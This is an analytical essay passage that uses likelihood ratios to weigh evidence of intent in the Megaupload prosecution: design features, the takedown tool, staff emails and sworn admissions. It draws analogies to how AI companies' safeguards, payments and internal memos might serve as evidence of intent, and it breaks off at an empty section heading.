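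Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 piracy-minded file hosts carry advertising and 60 of every 100 honest ones do, a ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that 60 of every 100 piracy-minded hosts pay for popular uploads and only 5 of every 100 honest ones do, a ratio of 12. A reviewer who starts out thinking a host is 20 per cent likely to be piracy-minded has odds of 1 to 4, and multiplies those odds by the ratio. Advertising alone would raise the probability to about 27 per cent, and payments alone would raise it to 75 per cent.

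Nobody seems to have surveyed real file hosts in this way, so any ratio for one of Megaupload's features is a rough judgement. The method still requires a reviewer to name the honest companies used for comparison, and the choice matters a lot. Dropbox mainly stores people's own files, WeTransfer sends large files from one person to another, and YouTube shows videos to the public. Deleting a file after a few days would be strange at Dropbox but is normal at WeTransfer. The fairest comparison for Megaupload is with honest companies that let strangers download files through links, as it did. Prosecutors can still compare it with Dropbox if Megaupload claimed to be the same kind of business.

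The group without intent also includes companies that tolerate misuse because it is profitable. A greedy and indifferent file host might adopt many of the same features as one that intends to promote piracy. Since *Cox*, such indifference is not enough for civil liability in copyright, so a feature that both companies would adopt but a scrupulous one would not may do little to prove purpose.

Features can also share an innocent explanation, as the landlady's painted window and heavier lock did. Three features with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4 only if they are independent. A company that decides to run a busy, free download site will probably carry advertising, delete unused files and buy fast servers, all for that one reason.

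### Advertising, deletion and fast servers

Megaupload links led to a download page with advertisements. Prosecutors reasoned that few users paid for the service, so the company needed as many downloads as possible to make money from advertisers. The Los Angeles Times' *Copyrights*, an opinion piece from January 2012, quotes the indictment's conclusion that this was "inconsistent with the concept of private storage".

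By the prosecutors' own figures, advertising brought in only about one seventh of the money they called criminal proceeds, so it can't have been the main reason for running the site. It is more useful as evidence against the claim that Megaupload was private storage. A woman who backs up her photographs might open the download page once, when her laptop breaks. If ten thousand strangers download a film, they open the page ten thousand times, and an advertiser pays for every visit. Advertising on that page therefore suits a company that expects files to circulate. A site where bands share demo recordings would have the same incentive, so the advertising is evidence of distribution but very weak evidence that the distribution was unlawful.

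The deletion rule has a similar limit. Megaupload deleted an unregistered user's file if nobody downloaded it within 21 days. Free members had 90 days, and paying subscribers were exempt. The US Department of Justice alleged that the company structured the site this way to discourage most users from long-term or personal storage. The rule certainly made free accounts useless for backups, since people usually download a backup only after losing the original.

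Techdirt's *Megaupload Details Raise Significant Concerns About What DOJ Considers Evidence*, published the day after the court unsealed the indictment, gives the innocent explanation. Techdirt is a technology blog that often criticizes copyright enforcement, but the article concedes that some of the allegations, if true, make it quite likely that Dotcom broke the law. It notes that people also used file hosts to send files too large for email. Once the recipient has the file, nobody needs the copy on the server. According to Techdirt, the image host Imgur also reserved the right to delete pictures that nobody had viewed for a long time.

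Imgur's deletion rule is closer to Megaupload's than WeTransfer's is, because WeTransfer deletes every file on schedule, however popular it is. Under Megaupload's rule, a film could stay online as long as strangers kept downloading it. That suits pirates, but any company short of disk space would also choose what to delete this way. The rule contradicts a claim to offer free backup, but it is only weak evidence against a claim to offer free file transfer.

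Lessig (2015), in *Affidavit of Lawrence Lessig*, noted that investigators had found 14.9 million unique video files on Megaupload's US servers, and that nobody had ever viewed about 42 per cent of them. Lessig, a Harvard law professor retained by Dotcom's US lawyers, took these six million or so videos as a sign that people used the site for backup. Some surely were backups, but others may have been pirated films that attracted no audience, recent uploads, or files that people downloaded without playing them on the site. The number is also hard to reconcile with the deletion rule, which should have removed a free member's untouched video after three months, though perhaps many of the unviewed videos belonged to subscribers. If the company didn't enforce the rule strictly, it is weaker evidence of what the company wanted.

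Prosecutors also pointed to the fast servers on which Megaupload kept its most popular files. Lessig describes these as an ordinary content delivery network, which stores copies of the most requested files in several places so that they travel a shorter distance to users. News sites and software companies use the same arrangement. Megaupload's system chose files by demand, and according to Ortmann's FBI interview it did so automatically. Any host of that size would want fast delivery, whether or not it intended to support piracy, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

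### Cash for popular uploads

Megaupload's rewards programme ran from September 2005 to July 2011, according to the indictment. In 2005 it offered $1 for every 1,000 downloads of a user's files if the files reached 50,000 downloads within three months, with bonuses of up to $5,000 for the most successful uploaders. By 2011 each download earned one point. At the top of the scale, a user could exchange five million points for $10,000, or $2 per 1,000 downloads.

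Prosecutors inferred that the company was buying pirated material. The rewards programme's terms prohibited infringing material, but its threshold of 50,000 downloads excluded nearly everyone who used the site to store files or send them to colleagues. A wedding video would rarely be downloaded that often, but a new Hollywood film easily could be, and the uploader could post it without having made it.

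Techdirt objects that plenty of videos become popular without infringing anything, and that paying for popularity should not count as evidence of a crime. Free software, game modifications and independent music can also attract large audiences. YouTube has shared advertising income with video makers since 2007, which resembles Megaupload's payments, but it had also begun giving copyright owners a system that could recognise their work and let them block it or take the income from it. Under its formula, Megaupload paid uploaders for each download whether or not they had a right to the file, unless someone at the company intervened.

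Lessig's strongest detail is the size limit. Downloads counted towards a reward only if the file was no larger than 100 megabytes, which he presents as a way to deter videos. The limit would have deterred someone who wanted to upload a whole film as one file, but most music albums, electronic books and small programs still qualified. So did films split into smaller files, as pirates commonly did. A 700-megabyte film fits into seven 100-megabyte files, and a viewer needs all seven. If the programme counted each file separately, the limit multiplied the reward for a complete film by seven. The limit is therefore some evidence that whoever chose it acted in good faith, but weak evidence that it worked.

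Other file hosts of the period also paid uploaders, and some offered $15 to $25 per 1,000 downloads, many times Megaupload's rate. Copyright owners were suing several of those hosts too, so showing that the practice was common isn't enough to lower the likelihood ratio. The defence would need examples of hosts that paid for downloads and attracted mainly lawful files. Many hosts changed their programmes after the Megaupload indictment, but this doesn't help either side much, because a guilty company would stop paying in case it was next, and an honest one might stop because it could no longer tell what prosecutors would call a crime.

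The payments remain among the most telling features because they went directly to people who supplied files for strangers. A company that wanted growth and was indifferent to piracy might have offered them too. Megaupload went further if its staff knew that particular recipients were pirates and paid them anyway, and their emails about rewards are relevant to that question.

### The 72-minute limit

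The streaming site Megavideo cut off free viewers after 72 minutes but let subscribers keep watching. Most feature films are longer than 72 minutes, so prosecutors alleged that the company had set the limit to turn people watching pirated films into paying customers.

The Los Angeles Times suggests an innocent explanation, that the limit made it harder to watch a film illegally. It did for anyone unwilling to pay, but this doesn't explain the company's motives very convincingly, because a company that wanted to stop people from watching pirated films would not sell them the rest of the film. Cost is a better innocent explanation. Streaming video uses a lot of network capacity, and free services often limit heavy users in the hope that some will subscribe.

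Amateur videos in those years usually ran for a few minutes, so the 72-minute limit would rarely have affected the people who watched them. It would have affected some people watching recorded lectures and concerts, and almost everyone watching a feature film. The choice of 72 minutes is therefore modest evidence about which viewers the company expected to pay. The evidence would be much stronger if a document showed that someone chose the number because of the length of films, and weaker if the number came from a calculation of network costs.

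### Search, the Top 100 and the "either way" objection

Visitors to Megaupload could not search its files. They found links on other websites, some of which had large catalogues of films and television programmes. Prosecutors alleged that Megaupload knew of these linking sites and relied on them for traffic, and that it left out a search function to conceal how much infringing material it held. Megavideo had a search function that filtered copyrighted works out of the results, and prosecutors alleged that this was also concealment.

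Critics answered that file-sharing companies had got into legal trouble for making infringing files easy to find. Napster kept a central index of its users' music, and a federal appeals court counted the index against it when ruling for the record companies in 2001. As Techdirt notes, courts had also treated a search engine as part of the case for inducement, and in the isoHunt litigation the site's lists of popular files were used as evidence against it. A lawyer could sensibly have advised Megaupload to offer neither a search engine nor such lists. If prosecutors then treat the missing search function as evidence of a conspiracy, both offering search and omitting it count against the company.

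This "either way" objection follows from probability. Suppose that 70 of every 100 piracy-minded hosts have a public search function, and 40 of every 100 honest ones do. Having one gives a ratio of 1.75 (70/40), which counts somewhat against a host. Lacking one gives a ratio of 0.5 (30/60), which counts in the host's favour. Whatever the figures, the presence and the absence of the same feature can't both be evidence of the same intent. A prosecutor who uses both against companies in the same position is wrong in at least one case.

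The prosecutor can avoid this problem by describing the feature more exactly. Besides its search box, IsoHunt had a list of films then doing well in cinemas and invited users to supply them. Megaupload can be criticised if it helped linking sites organise its pirated files while presenting itself as a private locker. But the existence of such sites is weak evidence of cooperation, because people will post links to files on any large host. Dropbox doesn't let strangers search its customers' files either, so without proof that Megaupload worked with the linking sites, its lack of a search function deserves a ratio of about 1, or slightly less.

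Megaupload also published a "Top 100" list of files. According to the indictment, the list left out the copyrighted works that were actually the most popular, to make the site look more legitimate. Two of Dotcom's colleagues, Ortmann and van der Kolk, have since accepted much of this. Ducklin's *Megaupload duo will go to prison at last* quotes the New Zealand judge who sentenced them in 2023 as saying that they and Dotcom had "curated 100 non-infringing files" for the page.

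Critics made the "either way" objection here as well. An accurate list would have advertised pirated films, as isoHunt's did, and Megaupload seems to have been accused of conspiracy for removing them from its list. The objection is weaker here than it was for search because a cautious company in Megaupload's position could have published no list, or a selection of lawful files under a name such as "staff picks". A hand-picked list titled "Top 100" misleads visitors, advertisers and copyright owners about what people were downloading, and an honest company has much less reason to publish one.

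The editing also shows that someone could identify at least some of the infringing files well enough to leave them off, but the list is better evidence of an attempt to mislead than of exact knowledge. Techdirt observes that record companies used file hosts to send out promotional copies, so a file's name does not reveal whether the uploader had permission. A guess can still be good enough for editing a list, because wrongly leaving off a lawful song does little harm. It may not be good enough for deleting the file, which might destroy somebody's work.

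Dotcom launched his next company, Mega, in January 2013. It encrypted files on the user's own computer and left the keys with the user, so the company could not read what it stored. Dotcom argued that this made users entirely responsible for copyright. Mirsaidi, in *Mega, Digital Storage Lockers, and the DMCA*, replies that the encryption, together with other features, might instead support a finding of liability. A host can thus be accused of knowing about infringement if it can read its users' files, or of avoiding that knowledge if it cannot. An AI provider faces similar accusations when it decides whether to keep records of its users' conversations. Many honest companies encrypt data or delete records to protect privacy, so in both cases a reviewer should look for evidence of why the company made its choice.

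### The removal tool: one stored file and five links

Copyright owners could use Megaupload's "Abuse Tool" to report infringing links. Prosecutors' objection to the tool depends on how the site stored identical files.

When a user uploaded a file, Megaupload's software calculated a 32-character fingerprint, called an MD5 hash, from its contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one character of a document almost certainly changes its hash. Megaupload used the hashes to avoid storing the same file twice, which is called deduplication. It had an obvious reason to save space, since it held up to 206 million unique files and leased 44 petabytes (44 million gigabytes) of storage from its two main hosting firms. Dropbox told its customers in 2011 that it might deduplicate their files too.

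Suppose that five people upload an identical copy of one film.

1. Anna, a pirate, uploads it first. The site stores the film, records its fingerprint and gives her link A, which she posts on a public forum.
2. Ben and Carla, also pirates, upload the same film. The software recognises the fingerprint, keeps only the existing copy, and gives them links B and C.
3. David works for the film's distributor and sends link D to festival judges. Ella has bought the film and keeps link E for her own use. Both links lead to the same stored copy.
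4. The studio finds link A on the forum and reports it through the Abuse Tool.
5. The tool disables link A. The film stays on the server, and links B, C, D and E still work.

Link A has now stopped working, so the studio may well conclude that the film is gone. If it later finds link B, it will probably think that somebody has uploaded another copy. Plagiarism Today's *Megaupload's DMCA Shell Games*, which explains the system with three uploaders, argues that this made it almost impossible for a copyright owner to clear a work from the site. Anna can also upload the film again and receive a new link to the same stored copy.

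The engineering defence begins with the point that if Megaupload had deleted the stored film, it would have cut off David and Ella, a distributor who had permission to share it and a customer who may have infringed nothing. Whether a use infringes copyright depends on who is using the work and how, but a fingerprint identifies only the contents of a file. A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, gives the example of a film-maker who sells five people access through a private link. One buyer uploads the film again and shares it publicly. The film-maker would want a takedown to remove the buyer's link and leave the original link working.

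This happens in practice. MacFie (2012), on the same list, recalls that when the media company Viacom sued YouTube, YouTube produced evidence that Viacom's own agents had uploaded some of the company's material. YouTube therefore couldn't have known that every copy of a Viacom clip was there illegally.

Prosecutors have a good reply to part of this, which is that Megaupload also kept a list of fingerprints for known child abuse material, deleted those files and blocked anyone from uploading them again. It therefore had the technical means to remove a stored file and all its links at once. Techdirt answers that the comparison is unfair, because child abuse material is illegal for anyone to possess, whereas one person may lawfully have a film that another is pirating. That is correct, so the treatment of child abuse material proves that Megaupload could delete files this way, but not that deletion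 was always the right response to a copyright notice.

But Megaupload had options between deleting the film for everyone and leaving every unreported link alone. It could have disabled the links that thousands of strangers were using and left private ones in place. It could have asked Ben, Carla, David and Ella whether they had permission. At the very least, it could have told the studio that other links led to the same film, without revealing anyone's name or harming any honest user.

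The law did not clearly favour Megaupload either. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created the safe harbour, requires a host to remove or disable access to infringing material once it receives a proper notice. Plagiarism Today reads this as applying to the work, so that disabling one link was not enough. Lessig argues that copyright owners use the Act by identifying particular links, and that prosecutors need a novel interpretation of it. In 2011 a New York judge ruled against MP3tunes, an online music locker that had disabled reported links but left the songs in the lockers of users who had obtained them through those links. Techdirt treated the wider question as still somewhat open. A company could reasonably have been unsure what the law required in 2009, but it had less reason to be unsure after the MP3tunes ruling.

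To estimate a likelihood ratio, it helps to know how other hosts handled the same problem. Plagiarism Today asked six of them, and only two answered. RapidShare said it deleted infringing files from its servers but didn't explain what happened to other links. Depositfiles said its system was completely unlike Megaupload's and declined to give details. Neither answer shows what an honest host normally did.

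The feature becomes much more damaging when combined with what the company told copyright owners. Ortmann and van der Kolk accepted in their statement of facts that the tool involved a "deliberate ambiguity", according to the sentencing remarks that Ducklin quotes. They accepted that the company gave the impression that it had removed infringing content when it had not, and that they intended takedown requests to make no material difference to the content's availability. The Law Association of New Zealand records that the judge treated conspiracy to commit fraud as the lead offence when she sentenced them. Their account has the weaknesses of any guilty plea made in return for a benefit. It also doesn't bind Dotcom, and the NZ Herald reported the judge's remark that he had not agreed to the statement.

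Eight years before those sentences, Lessig argued that the US evidence did not establish fraud, because it did not show that the messages had caused the owners any loss. His argument may matter a great deal at trial. But the difference between an awkward tool and a misleading one still matters to a reviewer judging intent, because many honest companies run bad complaint systems, while far fewer know exactly how a system fails and tell complainants that it works.

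Someone who only sends complaints may struggle to notice the difference. A software developer in Timaru, New Zealand, told the sentencing court that he had sent Megaupload at least 10 to 20 takedown requests, and that pirated copies of his program remained available. He would have seen much the same on an honest host if other users had kept uploading new copies. A better test is to upload a harmless file of one's own from two accounts, report one link and see whether the other still works. The reviewer can then compare the result with the company's description of the tool.

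### Features that seem to favour the defence

Reviewers should apply the same scepticism to evidence of innocence. Lessig lists several facts in Megaupload's favour. Its terms of use prohibited infringement, its policy was to close repeat infringers' accounts, and Ortmann told the FBI that it had closed some. It also negotiated with Disney, Warner Bros. and other copyright owners to help them remove files quickly.

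The terms of use are almost no evidence of good faith, because companies routinely have similar ones, and a company that intended piracy would want them even more. Giving large studios a direct way to disable links is better evidence, but only if the system did what the studios thought it did. In October 2009, four years after it opened, Megaupload registered an agent to receive DMCA notices. Lessig says that it had accepted notices from the beginning. The late registration could mean that the company was careless, or that it complied when it began to expect lawsuits.

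Missing safeguards can also have an innocent explanation. According to the indictment, Universal Music set conditions that Megaupload would have to meet before the two could discuss a licence, including filters to recognise music, faster removals and a limit on the number of downloads per file. Techdirt notes that the law required only one of Universal's conditions, action against repeat infringers. Honest companies often refuse to do more than the law requires, so such a refusal is weak evidence of intent. The download limit, however, would have cost Megaupload a great deal if most of its traffic went to pirated films, but hardly anything if people mostly shared files with friends. A company's reasons for rejecting a cheap safeguard can therefore be better evidence of intent than the absence of the safeguard.

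### How the features rank, and their AI counterparts

The order below is a judgement, based on how often an honest company running a public download site would have had the same feature.

| Feature | How well it discriminates | What it is best evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Removal tool, with misleading messages to copyright owners | Strongly | Knowledge and deception |
| Cash for popular uploads | Strongly, if staff knew whom they were paying | Purpose |
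| Hand-picked list with the title "Top 100" | Fairly well | Deception about how people used the site |
| 72-minute limit with a paid exemption | Modestly | Whom the company expected to pay |
| Deletion of unused files | Weakly | Distribution instead of free backup |
| Advertising on download pages | Weakly | Distribution instead of private storage |
| No public search | Hardly at all | Nothing without proof of work with linking sites |
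| Fast servers for popular files | Hardly at all | A large audience |

The removal tool is stronger evidence of intent than the payments because its innocent explanation accounts for the links that stayed up but not for the false impression given to copyright owners. In a civil copyright case after *Cox*, however, the payments may help a plaintiff more. They could amount to encouraging infringement, whereas the false impression might show only that the company tolerated piracy and lied to copyright owners to avoid trouble.

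The AI counterpart of the removal tool is a safeguard that does not do what the provider tells outsiders it does. Suppose a website lets users build and share custom image generators, and a woman reports one that produces sexual pictures of her. The company replies that it has dealt with the matter, but it has disabled only one address, and the same generator is still available at four others. As at Megaupload, the company might be able to explain the four addresses, but its reply would be harder to explain if it knew about them. A filter that clever users can get around, however, is poor evidence of bad intent, since nobody has built one that always works. The reviewer should compare what the company knew about the filter's failures with what it said about them.

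The closest counterpart to the rewards programme is a payment that rises with harmful use. Nearly all AI companies earn more when customers make more requests, which resembles Megaupload's advertising income. A closer match to the rewards would be a site that pays the makers of custom image generators for each picture, sets the threshold so that mostly generators of sexual images of real women qualify, and keeps paying after staff have learned what the pictures are. An innocent company might have started such a scheme to attract artists, so what it did after seeing who collected the money would be better evidence of intent than the original formula.

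An AI company could reproduce the false "Top 100" by publishing a gallery of landscapes and birthday cards as its users' most popular creations, when its records show that most requests are for something else. The same gallery would be fine if the company described it as a selection.

A paywall that appears just where harmful use begins is a counterpart to the 72-minute limit. A general limit of ten free pictures a day affects artists and abusers alike, and a company can justify it by the cost of computing. That justification is much weaker for a tool that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a blurred nude and charges to remove the blur, because the company has already paid to generate the picture and is selling the customer a clear view of it.

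## Read the company's internal communications

Internal emails and chats can show why a company built its product the way it did, which the product itself rarely shows. US prosecutors quoted dozens of these messages in the Megaupload indictment, but they picked them from years of correspondence, and no jury has heard the rest. A reviewer should ask what a message would help to prove before asking how bad it sounds. An employee who jokes about pirates may know about infringement without wanting it, and one who lies to a film studio may be hiding a problem he would like to be rid of.

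### Awareness

In a 2008 chat, Bram van der Kolk told Mathias Ortmann that they had "a funny business" and were "modern days pirates". Ortmann answered, "we're not pirates, we're just providing shipping services to pirates". Both men added smileys.

If Ortmann was at all serious, he knew that pirates used the site. But his joke is also a fair summary of the defence, since parcel companies carry stolen goods without sharing the thieves' aims. The two men mention no specific file or customer, so the exchange alone shows little more than the general knowledge of piracy that any large host has. It would prove more if other messages showed that they thought of pirates as their main customers.

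A plainer email is better evidence of knowledge. In May 2007 Google's AdSense service, which supplied advertisements to websites, told Dotcom that its reviewers had found numerous pages on his site with links to copyrighted content, gave examples, and said it would no longer work with him. The email was clearly serious, and Dotcom could have opened the links. Although an outsider's email can't show what its recipient wanted, it does establish when he had particular files to look at, and what he did about them is then evidence too.

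At the extradition hearing in 2015, the Crown lawyer Christine Gordon, who presented the US case, relied on two blunter admissions. In one, according to RNZ's *Court told of Dotcom's 'evil' warning*, the men described themselves as "not 100 percent legit". The other reads "not the dumb pipe we claim to be", a dumb pipe being a network that carries data regardless of content. The second phrase is more useful to prosecutors because it contrasts what the writer believed with what the company told outsiders, and so bears on deception as well as knowledge. Its value depends on why he thought the pipe wasn't dumb, since a host that blocks child abuse material isn't a dumb pipe either.

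### Purpose

The payments to uploaders are strong evidence of intent only if staff knew whom they were paying. In February 2007 van der Kolk sent Ortmann a list of proposed rewards, noting what each uploader had supplied. He wrote "Popular DVD rips", meaning films copied from discs, beside one payment of $100. Another uploader, also listed for $100, had more than ten complete films, some pornography and software with tools for generating fake licence keys. Van der Kolk described a third as a known paid user with Vietnamese content, and prosecutors say this uploader received at least $55,000 over time.

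These notes are much harder to explain away than the pirate joke. Van der Kolk had looked at the accounts, recognised what was in them and proposed a sum. He may have listed the contents so that Ortmann could refuse to pay some of the uploaders, and the payment records would show whether Ortmann did. If Ortmann approved the money, the defence could still argue that the uploaders had earned it by reaching the download threshold and that the films were incidental. A jury might well reject that argument, since the programme's terms gave the company a reason to refuse payment.

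Megaupload did sometimes turn uploaders away. In April 2007 van der Kolk reported that he had disqualified some for obvious copyrighted files, but had been "rather flexible". The defence can point out that he rejected pirates and said so in a private email, where he had no copyright owner to impress. Prosecutors can answer that he could evidently tell which files were infringing and chose how many to accept. Both readings fit the email, so a reviewer would want the list of who passed and who failed. If he was flexible about files whose status was doubtful, he was probably trying to apply the rule. If he rejected small uploaders and kept the ones who brought in the most traffic, the rule was there to save money or make the company look compliant.

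In his most damaging email, sent on 23 April 2009, Dotcom complained to colleagues that he had told them many times not to delete links "reported in batches of thousands from insignificant sources". He cited a batch of 14,000 reports from Mexico and justified his anger by saying "we lost significant revenue because of it".

A host can have good reason to distrust bulk reports, because automated notices are often wrong, and someone should check 14,000 of them before removing the links. But in the passage that prosecutors quote, Dotcom complained about revenue and the sender's unimportance, and did not claim that the reports were mistaken. The email therefore helps explain why the company kept reported material available, which the removal tool alone did not show. It also distinguishes Megaupload from Cox, because Dotcom thought Megaupload's income depended on these links, while Cox's subscribers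 paid the same fee whatever they did. Wanting income from infringement is still not the same as encouraging people to infringe, so a civil plaintiff would also need to show the payments or some other active step.

Later that year Warner, which could remove 2,500 links a day through the Abuse Tool, asked for a higher limit. Ortmann told Dotcom that a quick check suggested the removals were legitimate, and recommended agreeing because "we can afford to be cooperative at current growth levels". Dotcom approved a limit of 5,000. The exchange suggests that Megaupload was willing to let infringing links be removed, but weighed their removal against its growth.

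### Deception and personal infringement

The fraud counts depend mainly on what staff told outsiders. Prosecutors allege that staff assured copyright owners that the company had removed files or closed repeat infringers' accounts when it had not. Such an assurance is easier to test than a joke because a reviewer can compare it with that day's server records. Prosecutors cite one uploader, "VV", who allegedly posted nearly 17,000 files over six years and kept his account despite numerous takedown emails. If staff told any of the senders that they had closed his account, the tone of that message would hardly matter.

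The internal messages on this point are weaker evidence. Van der Kolk wrote that copyright holders would surely act if they knew how big the business was, and Ortmann replied that they had no idea it was making millions in profit every month. Most private companies hide their profits, and many do so because they expect to be sued.

According to Motherboard, Dotcom's lawyer, Ron Mansfield, answered the fraud theory by arguing that under a US Supreme Court ruling prosecutors can't charge copyright infringement as fraud. The defence also maintained that the Crown had emphasised fraud only because the extradition treaty mentions fraud but not copyright. The treaty's wording may explain why Gordon framed the case as she did, but it doesn't settle whether the assurances were true.

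Some messages concern the staff's personal use of files. One employee asked another for "some links to the series called 'Seinfeld'", and in 2006 van der Kolk sent someone 100 links to recordings by the trance DJ Armin van Buuren. Staff could search the company's internal database, which the public couldn't. Such messages may help prove that the individuals infringed copyright themselves and knew of particular infringing files. But they are poor evidence of the business's purpose, because employees of honest companies also watch pirated television.

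Van der Kolk's report to Ortmann in February 2007 that "Kim really wants to copy Youtube one to one" is different because it attributes a plan for the business to the man who ran it. Prosecutors allege that staff then copied videos from YouTube to Megavideo. The report is still second-hand, and a jury would want to know what Dotcom actually asked for.

### Translation, jokes and missing context

The line that attracted most attention at the hearing came from a Skype message Dotcom sent to Ortmann in August 2010. As the Crown read it out, Dotcom warned that at some point "a judge will be convinced about how evil we are". Perry (2015), in *'Modern-day pirate' Kim Dotcom's words now used against him*, reported this among the jokes that prosecutors said showed the men revelling in their role.

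Dotcom had written in German. According to RNZ's *Interpreter says FBI translation 'inaccurate'* (2015), Mansfield told the court that the Crown had not disclosed that it was quoting an FBI translation. He said three independent translators had instead translated the sentence as "a judge will be talked into how bad we allegedly are". A freelance interpreter, Anita Goetthans, testified that the FBI's version contained several errors, including "evil" where "bad" would be better.

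The word "allegedly" matters more than the choice between "evil" and "bad". In the FBI's version, Dotcom seems to concede that the description is true. In the other version, he expects a judge to believe an accusation, as an innocent man with powerful enemies might. If the second translation is right, an innocent man would be about as likely to write the message as a guilty one. A court could resolve most of this by reading the German and the surrounding conversation with a translator hired by neither side.

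Mansfield went further and called the translation an intentional misrepresentation. TorrentFreak's *Kim Dotcom Finally Launches Extradition Defense* (2015) reported that he also accused the US of using evidence selectively. His charge against the translators is itself an inference about intent, and the errors alone are not enough to support it, since a hurried translator can drop a word by accident.

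Dotcom also told Ortmann not to keep a log of their Skype chats because there was "too much s***" in them. He may have feared an investigation, but people also dislike keeping records of insults, gossip and careless talk, and many companies now delete chats automatically.

Dotcom's lawyers gave a more specific example of missing context. In June 2010, US investigators served a warrant concerning 39 pirated films on servers that Megaupload leased. Ortmann wrote in an email that the fingerprints in the warrant matched mostly very popular files, which more than 2,000 users had uploaded. Prosecutors noted that 36 of the films were still on the servers in November 2011. On their own, these facts suggest that Megaupload knew exactly which files were illegal and kept them. The defence replied that Megaupload was cooperating with a secret investigation of someone else, and left the files alone to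 avoid destroying evidence or alerting the suspects. Prosecutors dispute that explanation, which the indictment did not mention.

Selection can distort the evidence even if every quotation is accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that each message at an honest company has a one-in-a-million chance of sounding criminal out of context. In an archive of a million messages, the chance of finding at least one such line is about 63 per cent. If a guilty company would certainly have one, finding it is only about 1.6 times as likely at a guilty company as at an honest one. Investigators with a large archive should therefore report how much they searched and how often similar lines appear. The payment list avoids most of this problem because it was part of a specific decision about money.

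It also matters who wrote a message and who read it. The exchange about shipping services was between Ortmann and van der Kolk. Under US rules of evidence, prosecutors may use one conspirator's statement against another only if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to further it. An email that proposes payments can meet that test, but idle banter often doesn't. The NZ Herald reported that the judge who sentenced the two men described Dotcom as responsible for policy and direction but without the technical ability to run the site. She took this description from the police summary, which Dotcom had not agreed to. If it is right, a programmer's note may be weak evidence of what Dotcom knew, but his own email about lost revenue is good evidence of policy.

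None of these weaknesses prevented extradition. Judge Dawson concluded in 2015 that nothing the defence had argued came "near to undermining" the US case, according to a post on a University of Akron blog. Techdirt's *Judge's Opinion On Kim Dotcom Shows An Unfortunate Willingness To Ignore Context* criticised Dawson for accepting the prosecutors' explanation of the missing search function, which he supported by quoting a Skype discussion between Ortmann and van der Kolk. The criticism has some force, but at an extradition hearing the judge did not have to choose the better reading of each message.

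### The account two defendants agreed to swear

As part of their arrangement with the authorities, Ortmann and van der Kolk agreed to swear that the police summary of facts was true. According to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand, this meant confirming that the company had designed and run Megaupload as a "sophisticated mechanism for defrauding copyright owners". They would also confirm that their cover story, that Megaupload was a neutral storage service that acted responsibly on complaints, was "part of the deception".

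None of the messages above goes this far, and few people were better placed to know than the chief technical officer and the head programmer. But their deal also gave them a strong incentive to agree with the prosecution. The 75 per cent reductions in their sentences, only partly for helping the US, spared Ortmann almost eight years in prison and van der Kolk seven and a half, and the US stopped trying to extradite them.

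An incentive lowers the likelihood ratio because it makes people more willing to swear to something false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 insiders at a fraudulent company would sign such an account. At an honest company, only 1 in 100 would sign without an incentive, but perhaps 30 would sign to avoid extradition and eight years in prison. The incentive would then lower the ratio from 90 to 3.

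Dotcom accuses the two men of this. According to Gizmodo's *The Guys Who Ran Piracy Site Megaupload Sentenced to 2.5 Years* (2023), he said that they had avoided extradition "by falsely accusing me". He has an obvious interest in discrediting them, but their own lawyer's statements at sentencing are more awkward for the prosecution. The NZ Herald reported that he told the court Ortmann had not understood that he was "harming people", and objected that the Crown was using the police summary to make accusations with no basis in the evidence. A jury might accept that a man can defraud film studios without thinking of them as people he is hurting, but Dotcom's lawyers would certainly ask about it.

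The best check on the sworn account may be the computers that police took from Ortmann and van der Kolk in 2012. Litigation and encryption kept US investigators from analysing them until the two men consented to their transfer. Anything the men wrote on those machines predates the deal by a decade. If they discussed neutral storage as a cover story at the time, the sworn account adds little to that evidence. If the phrase first appeared in the police summary, the defendants were accepting a description when they had strong reasons to do so.

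### Adding a document to the design evidence

An internal document can be far stronger evidence than several suspicious features. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer believes that 1 in 50 file hosts is built for piracy, which gives prior odds of 1 to 49. One host has three features that are each twice as common among piracy-minded companies as among honest ones. Multiplying by 2 three times raises the odds to 8 to 49, a probability of about 14 per cent.

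The reviewer then finds a document with a likelihood ratio of 50, such as an email in which a manager approves a payment because the uploader's pirated films bring in customers. The odds become 400 to 49, a probability of about 89 per cent. Without the features, the same document would have brought the odds to 50 to 49, or almost exactly even.

This calculation assumes that the three features are independent. If they share one innocent explanation, their combined ratio may be only 2. The features then raise the probability to about 4 per cent, and the document raises it to about 67 per cent. A civil jury could still find against the company at that probability, but a reviewer who had reported 89 per cent would have been badly overconfident.

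The document may also overlap with the features as evidence. Van der Kolk's list of payments shows that the company paid uploaders, so a reviewer who has already counted the rewards programme should count only the new information that he knew what some recipients had uploaded. The ratio of 50 also depends on how the document is read. If a corrected translation reduced it to 5, the first calculation would give about 45 per cent.

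### Two kinds of memo at an AI company

AI companies write a lot about how people might abuse their products. Many pay testers to attack a model before release, a practice called red-teaming, and the testers' reports describe in detail how they got it to produce malicious code or sexual images. A prosecutor could quote almost any page of such a report to prove that the provider knew of a risk. But careful companies write more of these reports than careless ones, and a company that wants the misuse has little reason to look for it. A memo that identifies a risk can therefore be good evidence that the company knew of the risk and mild evidence that it didn't intend the misuse.

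The reply to the memo usually matters more than the memo itself. Suppose an engineer at an image-generation company reports that one request in thirty is for a nude picture of a real person, and that a filter would stop most of them. Her manager might reply that the filter also blocks swimwear shops and ask her to improve it. He might say the filter has to wait because the launch is on Friday, which could be reckless. Or he might tell her to drop it because those customers renew their subscriptions more often than anyone else. The last reply resembles Dotcom's email about lost revenue. It is evidence that the company had a motive to let the misuse continue, and if the company later advertises to those customers or designs features for them, it will be hard to argue that it did so by accident.

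Real documents often don't give the reason for a decision. In January 2026 New Mexico, which was suing Meta over child safety, filed internal documents in court in which staff said they had pushed to let parents turn off the company's AI chatbots and had been overruled. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. A refusal like this could reflect a wish to keep teenagers talking to chatbots or a preference for another safeguard. To tell which, the reviewer would need the discussion that led to the decision and a record of what the company did instead.

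A formal policy can't be dismissed as one employee's opinion. In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that treated some romantic or sensual conversation with children as acceptable. Staff from the legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistakes and removed them. The approval is strong evidence of what the company was prepared to permit, but weaker evidence that anyone there wanted such conversations.

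### Whether lawsuits discourage safety documents

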